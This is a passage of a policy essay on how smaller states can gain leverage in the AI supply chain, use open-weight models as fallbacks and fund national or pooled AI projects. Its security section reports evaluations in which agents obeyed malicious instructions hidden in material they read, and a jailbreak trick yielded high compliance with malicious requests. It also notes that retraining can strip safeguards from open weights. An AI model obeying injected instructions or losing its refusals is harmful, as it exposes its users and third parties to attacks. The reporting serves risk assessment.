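Minerals usually give a state less leverage than machines do. Deposits exist in many countries, and a buyer can stockpile ore or metal while somebody opens another mine. Refining often gives a state more leverage than mining. China produces more raw silicon than any other country, yet Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon China used. China's hold over rare earths likewise depends as much on its refineries as on its mines. Many states only mine a mineral and ship it abroad for refining, which may leave another country with the leverage.

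Electricity and land matter most in bargaining before a data centre is built. A company choosing a site can compare offers from several governments, and a host that asks for too much loses the project. But good sites with spare power and a grid connection can be scarce for a few years, and a host that has one can get better terms during that time. After construction, the company can't move the building, which gives the host some leverage. The host still can't demand much, because it needs foreign chips, repairs and models to make the data centre useful. The UAE is in this position with its Abu Dhabi campus.

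### What national strategies leave out

A government needs to know its position in the AI supply chain before it can use it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published in November by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which are the things needed to build or run AI, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. Liu and Turobov compared each country's place in the chain with what governments say about it in 117 policy and regulatory documents. The documents come from the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and most of the 47 countries and territories in the study.

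They record a supplier's headquarters separately from where the work happens. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 is produced or operated on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of finished chips.

Hosting head offices and hosting factories call for different policies. Switzerland can regulate the head offices and review foreign takeovers, but another government has authority over the factories. Vietnam can inspect a plant, tax it or halt its exports, but a foreign board decides whether to expand it or leave. According to Liu, Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one to eight per cent in ten years. If foreign firms build most of those plants, Vietnam will get jobs and some legal authority over the work, but not control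 of the technology. TSMC's move into Arizona will leave Taiwan with the headquarters while some of the production goes to the United States. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting head offices or factories does not prove that a government has control.

The policy documents cover the chain very unevenly. About a third of all their references to specific elements concern just four of them:

- public subsidies and state investment;
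- standards and the bodies that set them;
- rules on where data is hosted and who governs it;
- national and specialised datasets.

Another third of the 137 elements do not appear in any document. Governments tend to name finished or familiar things, such as language models and investment, and to leave out materials, chip design, packaging and networking hardware. Some important suppliers are obscure, such as the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. It is best known for MSG but also makes an insulating film used in AI chips, and it was struggling to meet demand, according to Sherwood News' *What does delicious Asian food seasoning have to do with a potential*.

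Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026) described the result as showing that a third of the chain is "invisible" to governments. That is a slight overstatement, because officials may know about a material that their AI strategy doesn't mention and may deal with it under trade or defence policy. A government may also prefer not to publicise a position that a rival could try to copy or buy.

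The counts also do not measure leverage. Firms that supply the same element count as one position, whatever their combined share of the world market. Nine Swiss positions could therefore give less leverage than a single Dutch one. The study is more useful as a list of positions that a government could check for substitutes, replacement time and legal control. Chatham House recommends an audit of this kind, followed by investment in only one or two areas and a power to block foreign takeovers of key companies.

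### Whether to use a chokepoint

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the most direct advice to seek such positions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) argues that leverage at chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future the paper considers, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a country that supplies something essential is more likely to keep its access. Governments also have to start early. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much they would matter for AI.

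Brookings agrees that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply things the American technology industry depends on, but warns against treating these supplies as "instruments of pressure". A threat would invite the confrontation these countries are trying to avoid. Washington could respond with tougher licence conditions on AI processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through its security ties. Brookings would prefer both sides to recognise that they need each other and show restraint.

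The two positions are closer than they sound. Carnegie's paper also supports interdependence that makes the United States reluctant to cut a country off, which requires no threat. Brookings recommends that allies prepare for American pressure with stockpiles, several suppliers and computing work they can move elsewhere, which would also make a threat easier to carry out. The two disagree about whether a government should ever say that it might stop supplies.

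The evidence mostly favours Brookings on that point, at least for a smaller state acting alone. Japan's restrictions pushed South Korea to find substitutes, and the Dutch could not have outlasted the United States in a trade fight. China did win a concession with its rare-earth controls in 2025, but its economy is large enough to absorb American retaliation. Relying on quiet interdependence did little for the Dutch either, however. American officials spared them the harsher rule out of regard for the alliance, and an administration that cares less about alliances has less reason to do so.

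Chatham House suggests that a country instead offer its specialised capability to a frontier developer in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A supplier can best ask for this while its product is scarce. But in June 2026 Anthropic could not have honoured such a guarantee, because the US government had forbidden it to serve foreign users. The US government would also have to make the promise, preferably including exemptions from future export controls.

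Pursuing chokepoints also takes money and attention. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht favours building a national strategy around bottlenecks between AI progress and its real-world effects, which could include automated laboratories as well as chip equipment. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) emphasise adapting frontier AI to a country's own government and economy, where they think middle powers can compete and even lead. Adaptation is probably the better use of public money for a country with no ASML and little prospect of creating one, though it would still need a model that nobody can switch off.

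## Open-weight models as a fallback

Many developers, most prominently Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so any government can already run these models on its own computers. Its requests then no longer pass through the developer's servers, and neither the developer nor the developer's government can interrupt the service. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at other chokepoints.

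This protection applies only to downloaded copies of a model. People who use DeepSeek's free chatbot depend on a Chinese company's servers, just as Fable 5's users depended on American ones. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days so that other organisations could host the model themselves.

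### What it takes to run one

Chips are the largest requirement. The biggest Chinese open-weight model released between January and July 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need at least 18 to load one copy, and several times as many to serve thousands of officials at once.

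Smaller models need far less computing power. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation and electricity use but not memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, can run on one good workstation.

A government that runs open-weight models on American chips still depends on the United States, but for hardware rather than models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Dependence on chips is milder, because chips already in a data centre keep working when the next shipment is refused. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve alongside stockpiled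 processors.

The ministry also needs engineers to install the model, patch the software around it and replace it when a better one appears, since the downloaded files don't update themselves. Its applications have to work with more than one model. Models respond differently to the same instructions and call outside tools in different ways, so switching models can break a working system. The ministry can catch such failures early by regularly testing the reserve model on cases from its own work.

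Some public bodies have gone further and adapted open-weight models to local needs or trained their own. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its SEA-LION model by further training Alibaba's Qwen on Southeast Asian languages. A Swiss public consortium trained its own model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

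### The gap and the price

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement of how far these models trail the best closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

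Other tests give longer gaps, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of them. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today.

| Test | Open-weight model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
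| General index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 | The most capable at the time | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Leading open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine benchmarks, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months | CAISI |

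Part of the spread comes from testing different models at different times, and part may come from the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Raschka's index, Kimi's lag would be closer to six months. The same analysis cautions that test results can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose faults can lower the scores.

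The price advantage also depends on the measure. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), which summarises a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But some models use many more tokens than others for the same task. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites figures from the firm Artificial Analysis that put the cost per task at $0.95 for Kimi K3, $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. On this measure, Kimi was only about a tenth cheaper than OpenAI's model.

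These prices are all for hosted services. A ministry running its own copy pays for the chips even when no one is using them, so a fallback that sits idle most of the year could cost more per answer than Fable 5. A self-hosted copy makes more sense as insurance, or if the ministry uses it for routine work every day.

### Where people use Chinese models

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, and found use in Africa two to four times as high as in other regions, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. American services are restricted or hard to get in several of these countries. DeepSeek was also often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, as ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing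 nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) noted. In much of this market, people were using the chatbot they could get, so DeepSeek's share is weak evidence of a preference for China.

*AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, measures AI use in 147 economies. Its researchers use anonymised data from devices running the company's software and adjust for how many people own computers and phones. The adjustment matters most in poor countries, where most people go online by phone. Researchers at the RAND Corporation instead counted visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites. They acknowledge that web traffic misses anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, according to Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026).

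That omission is serious here because only private copies work as a fallback. Download counts fill part of the gap. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. But one engineer can download a model many times. 华尔街见闻 also reports that, among Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known, only 1 per cent are of models with more than 100 billion parameters. So very few people who download Chinese models are installing a substitute for Fable 5.

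### Bias, security and removable safeguards

Running a Chinese model at home keeps the ministry's documents out of China and avoids any filter that the developer applies on its own website, but it doesn't remove what the developer trained into the weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. This bias matters far more in a schools chatbot than in a program that sorts invoices. Further training can reduce it, but somebody has to know which topics to check.

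The security results were worse. In simulated tests, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. When the evaluators used a common trick to get around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Governments should still check for both weaknesses before they let a newer model read outside email or run commands.

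Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A ministry can add filters to its own copy, but it can't stop criminals from removing the safeguards on theirs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The open weights that protect a smaller state from a cut-off therefore also help people who attack its hospitals, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

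### Chinese limits on new releases

A published model stays available, but it slowly loses its value as a fallback unless developers keep publishing new ones. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A government seeking independence would need the opposite, because Beijing or the company could later shut off the hosted services.

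The draft is milder towards open weights than this suggests. It would simplify licences for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. Brand and Lambert (2026), who follow open models closely, thought the alarm overblown because approvals would be automatic, though they noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Beijing could later use the same framework for stricter control. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and officials can still refuse a simplified licence.

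### The distillation dispute

Chinese developers might also find it harder to keep up. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models (training on their outputs) on an "industrial scale". The agencies said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The agencies also said the companies sent requests by several routes to get around access limits and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The named companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make most of the leading open-weight models.

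A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected the accusations as unfounded and credited China's progress to its own efforts. The commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry's response defends distillation more than it denies it. Distillation is common, and the American complaint is mainly about breaking the companies' terms of use.

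If a large part of the Chinese models' quality comes from distillation, better defences at American companies would widen the gap between smaller states' fallback and the leading American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced such defences in October, including limits on users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the next month with a gap of 64 days, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 at its release. This is weak evidence that Chinese models can keep up despite the defences, because Moonshot had probably done most of the training before October. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

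### American penalties and American weights

Washington has so far not imposed a general ban on Chinese models. In June 2026 it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, although an interagency panel had approved the step, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Neither an Entity List designation nor the procurement ban prohibits another country's ministries from running a Chinese model. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, and its models remain among the most capable available to download. The risk is greater for companies that sell to the US government, and for states that fear Washington will count the use of a Chinese model against them when it reviews chip licences.

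These states could use American open-weight models instead. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, a modest lag to accept to avoid a quarrel. Buyers need to check whether an American model is derived from a Chinese one. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted versions of Chinese models. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the Homeland Security order covers models derived from DeepSeek's.

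### Tasks a fallback covers

These models can do most office work. Companies already use cheaper systems for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that both kinds can handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A tax office or a hospital's records department that had installed and tested such a model could keep working through a long cut-off.

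Cyber defence is the clearest exception. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found that the model performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Earlier British tests also found a longer gap on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tasks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A few months' delay matters more here than in summarising documents, because an attacker with the newer model can find flaws that the defender's older one misses. Delay also matters more in frontier scientific research and in long projects that an agent has to finish alone.

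An open-weight fallback would have helped less in June 2026 than people alarmed by the cut-off assumed. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so Fable 5's foreign users could still do routine work. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which no open-weight model could replace. A fallback would help most if Washington withdrew all American models from a country at once.

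## National models and pooled projects

A government that downloads an open-weight model still depends on a foreign developer to train the next one. Partly for this reason, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and India are paying for models or data centres of their own. They are spending far less than American technology companies, and they still need American hardware or cloud services. Several policy groups want such states to pool their money. Critics think most of them should make better use of the models they can buy instead of trying to catch up.

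### Japan's model for robots

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda own most of Noetra, a company that will train a Japanese foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) for robots and factory machines. The government selected Noetra and the research institute AIST for a national project on 30 June 2026. Noetra will receive ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) in subsidies this fiscal year and about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. Its 44 investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and its main shareholders lend it engineers.

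Noetra had not yet built a model when full-scale research began in July. It is starting on computers run by Japanese providers and plans to open its own cluster in June 2028. It wants to build a language and reasoning model first, then one that also handles images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030, it hopes to have a model that understands physical space well enough for use in the real world.

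Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, justifies the project on the practical grounds that a factory could stop if a foreign AI system controls its production line and a change in foreign law restricts that system. A Noetra model running inside the factory would remove that danger, but Noetra needs American hardware to train it. According to NVIDIA (2026), the training cluster will have 27,500 of the company's Rubin processors and 140 megawatts of capacity, less than the first phase of Stargate UAE. Nvidia is supplying the whole system at an undisclosed price, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The cluster won't use chips from Preferred Networks, a Japanese firm that designs its own AI processors, even though the firm's chief executive leads Noetra's model development.

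Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, wants Noetra to use Japanese data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI. Companies can contribute without showing rivals their raw data by using federated training, in which each plant trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. China is a formidable competitor, however, because its firms have more machines to learn from. According to Brookings, China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan.

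### South Korea's competition

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing domestic consortia. Brookings reports that Epoch AI's list of notable models gained four Korean entries from the first half of 2026. Some of these models may have come from outside the project, but Noetra and the EU's data-centre programme have not yet produced comparable results.

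A competition among several teams lets officials compare working models before they commit more money, and the programme can continue if one team fails. But competition also divides a limited supply of chips and engineers. South Korea is strong in memory chips but depends on American companies for AI processors.

### Europe's gigafactories and Mistral

The EU's main programme pays for computing. InvestAI, which the European Commission announced in February 2025, was supposed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of these data centres. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU budget, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

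Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk since the announcement. The total would still exceed the original €20 billion if the investors contribute. The first sites should open around mid-2028.

France's Mistral is the obvious candidate to train a model in these buildings. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). It has also begun selling computing capacity and hosting other developers' models. Mistral relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Its position among consumers is weak even in France, where *Airbus for AI*, Public AI's proposal for a pooled developer, puts its chatbot's market share below 4 per cent.

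The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 has a headline figure of €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission has not decided who will pay and is consulting member states and the European Investment Bank.

### India's languages and the spending gap

India's aims are more modest. Chatham House describes a $1.25 billion strategy for home-grown models and public–private partnerships, meant to bring AI to people outside the big cities. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* puts the IndiaAI Mission at $1.1 billion, but the difference may only reflect exchange rates. The mission backs a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages from the start-up Sarvam AI. The largest recent Chinese open-weight model is about 26 times as large. Indian government platforms still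 run on Amazon's cloud.

That dependence matters less for India than it would for a state trying to reach the frontier, because a model that answers a question about a pension in the caller's own language is useful even if it is poor at mathematics. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI has a similar aim and has help from Google Cloud, Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen and China's Tsinghua University. The main risk for these projects is that few people will use them. Chatham House thinks gaps in skills and internet access hold back AI use in Indonesia, despite its population of 280 million.

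| Programme | Public money | Results by mid-2026 | Main foreign inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Noetra | About $6.1 billion over five years | Timetable and research team | Nvidia's processors and networking | Asia Times; Noetra; The Next Web |
| South Korea: sovereign model project | No figure | Four notable Korean models, not necessarily all from the project | American processors | Brookings |
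| EU: gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Tender for up to seven sites | American chips and cloud services | Brookings; Chatham House |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | $1.1–1.25 billion | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model | Amazon's cloud | Sacra; Chatham House |

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to make combined capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. At that rate they spend as much as Noetra's five-year subsidy in a little over three days, and as much as the full €30 billion for the gigafactories, private money included, in less than three weeks. These companies build largely to serve customers around the world, so a state that only wants to train a model needs less. Even with a generous allowance for this, the national programmes are far too small to reach the frontier.

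### What states could pool

Training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so five governments that each train a similar model pay five times for roughly the same thing. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", under which AI middle powers would jointly run large training jobs and share computing, testing, energy investment and some datasets, but keep whatever doesn't need scale national. Companies, universities and ministries in each country would adapt the common models to their own languages and industries, and could still use American or Chinese models where these worked better.

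Members would also buy AI chips jointly and keep a reserve. A joint order would give Nvidia more reason to keep the group as a customer, and the reserve could help a member whose deliveries stopped. The arrangement would still be subject to American jurisdiction, and stored chips lose value quickly.

Brookings proposes concentrating the effort on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence. Buyers in these sectors may refuse a Chinese system however cheap it is, because they care who controls it. This is a sensible choice of market, though a small one compared with general-purpose AI.

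Other plans differ in how much countries would share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, proposes a multinational partnership to build frontier AI. *Programmable Sovereignty*, from the Portulans Institute, proposes pooling mainly computing, with the EU's joint supercomputer programme, EuroHPC, as a precedent. Liu prefers small coalitions around complementary products. Her example is optical components for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part. Such a coalition doesn't need a common fund, but it also doesn't produce an AI model.

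### Paying with orders

The most promising part of the Brookings plan is reciprocal procurement. Each government would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories to members' products, and would let other members' companies compete for its contracts. A developer with guaranteed orders can borrow against them and gets early data from real use, which matters for robots.

EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Redirecting half a per cent of that would provide as much money each year as the entire public contribution to the gigafactories, without a new tax or EU fund. The cost would be less visible, since it might take the form of a hospital paying more for a worse system. World Trade Organization and EU rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings would rely on the security exceptions in those rules, but governments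 would probably have to defend using them in a dispute.

The EU has been cautious about preferring even its own suppliers. Under its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, according to Nolan. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. If member states won't reserve more contracts for European suppliers, they are unlikely to reserve many for Japanese and South Korean ones.

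Procurement also wouldn't cover the full cost. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in physical and industrial AI needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, but existing European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions. It proposes a European Strategic AI Bond. Investors would probably buy it, but changes to the EU's long-term budget and revenue system need every member's consent, and revenue changes also need national ratification. The EU also starts repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028, and opponents could challenge the legal basis for new common debt in court.

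### Who would run it, and where it would stall

Under the Brookings plan, countries and companies would get access to shared computers and technology in proportion to what they contributed. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them, and professionals would make the technical decisions. Members could keep their national projects and their deals with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets to them.

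Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to link European cloud providers, had an association for setting standards, little capital and no one responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The comparison is a good argument for setting up a company instead of a forum. It is less useful for predicting whether the company would succeed, because an AI model falls behind within months, while an airliner can sell for decades.

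A pooled project may well stall over the choice of sites. EU members already compete over who will host computing, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. The delay could do more harm than a poor choice of site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of American data centres and found that a one-year delay cost more than a doubling of electricity prices. Japan and South Korea also have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer, although Brookings proposes starting with a small group built around Noetra's existing work.

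Washington might object as well. In its draft letter on Pax Silica, the State Department warned against "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings points out that this wording could cover a project with no Chinese involvement. The United States could retaliate, and it could also offer one member a better deal than the pool could.

### The price of reaching the frontier

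A pool for hospital software and robots would still leave its members without a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that building one would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures could be well off but thinks their order of magnitude is right.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
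| Energy rebates, payments to host regions and other political support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for equity they give up elsewhere | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity, generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with coding | $3 billion |

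Leicht would organise the project like a private frontier developer, with a senior official from each country handling relations with its government. Members would own shares and lose their money if they left early. If Washington blocked the project's chip supply, members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, a threat that smaller states have found hard to use. With luck, the project would deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch.

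He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founding members. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. The same doubt applies to the Brookings plan, which starts with Japan and South Korea, though a project for factory robots would alarm Washington less than a rival to OpenAI.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, a follower cannot study or distil them, and a second-best model is no defence against someone using the best one. If the United States keeps selling them, buying is cheaper than building. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, writes that Leicht thinks middle powers should band together and build frontier models. But in his essay, Leicht recommends the full project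 only if frontier models prove decisive and the United States proves unreliable, and he predicts that governments won't pay for it.

### The permanent periphery

Leicht thinks that pursuing sovereign AI does harm under ordinary conditions. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how this could happen. A government requires its offices, and later its companies, to use a domestic model that is worse than the American one. Companies with worse tools lose customers abroad and ask for protection, so the government shields more of the economy, which then falls further behind. The country may still grow, but it has less and less that faster-growing economies want to buy, and so less influence over them.

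South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and then entered world markets successfully. But Leicht argues that they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, while today's middle powers are ageing and would have to re-enter a market that AI was speeding up.

The first step in his argument is more plausible than the later ones. National champions do attract protection, and a government that has paid for one will be reluctant to admit that the champion has failed. But the current programmes are a long way from closing off an economy. Noetra isn't meant to replace ChatGPT, and the EU would leave about 90 per cent of public cloud contracts open to all suppliers. The spiral also depends on the best models being much more useful than the next best across most of the economy, which is far from certain.

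Leicht proposes that these countries offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for access to the models run there. Leicht also wants them to make it easier for workers to change jobs, with generous temporary unemployment benefits and retraining as in Denmark, and to invest in industries that AI will need, such as manufacturing and biotechnology. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly argues for using narrower systems in farming, shipbuilding and health care. Sandra Wachter of Oxford, whom Nolan interviewed, favours small, efficient models and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost.

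A country can benefit from adopting AI faster without winning a race, but losing access to foreign models does more damage when more of its economy runs on them. Leicht thinks Washington would hesitate to abandon computing already running in a partner's territory. That is less reassuring after the June 2026 order, which applied to foreign users everywhere.

### The bargaining value of a weaker model

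A country with a weaker model in reserve need not accept whatever terms the seller of a better one offers, because it can refuse to pay more than the better model's extra usefulness is worth. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* lists three risks for importers: higher prices, rationed supply and a cut-off. A weaker model helps most with prices. During rationing it can take over routine work, leaving the scarce frontier model for harder tasks, and in a cut-off it can keep basic services running. Leicht accepts that Mistral could serve as a joint fallback for European allies, provided governments don't force everyone to use it.

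This weakens his all-or-nothing argument against fast followers. The June cut-off was brief and partial, so it fits neither open sale nor a permanent lockout. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises the honesty of *The Moonshot* but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. *Synthetic Nonalignment*, by the blogger vizierprime, argues that a state should aim to be able to leave a supplier even if it never becomes independent. Running a modest model of its own helps the state understand what it is renting. France's "trusted cloud" services, which put American technology under French legal control, provide some time. The head of France's cybersecurity agency estimated that they could keep operating for six to twelve months without updates from their American partners.

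The bargaining argument has a gap. Any government can already threaten to switch to a free Chinese open-weight model, so a national model strengthens its position only to the extent that it improves on that option. It could offer better local-language skills, freedom from Chinese political bias and protection if Beijing restricts new releases. The engineers may be worth more than the model, because a team that has trained one can also adapt and test models published by others. But a supplier has little reason to offer better terms if it knows that no ministry has tried running its services on the alternative.

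## When hedging pays

A foreign AI supplier can exploit a smaller state that adopts its systems, but a state that holds back may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls these dangers dependency and weakness. A state can hedge by keeping ties to both powers and a fallback, which lets it use foreign AI with less exposure to one supplier. But hedging costs money and may provoke the supplier. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how AI develops, which no government can predict.

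### Four scenarios

In an October 2026 paper, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues describe four scenarios, depending on whether the best models improve quickly or slowly and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The frontier premium is their term for the gap between those models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

Chokepoint World, which combines fast progress with a large premium, is the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation, and American export controls help keep the United States ahead in chips, so Chinese models fall further behind. Washington then has the ability to restrict access and a reason to do so. The Carnegie paper predicts that national security agencies will push for limits as models' cyber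 and military abilities far exceed those of Mythos. Allied government agencies might get access, but the public would get very little.

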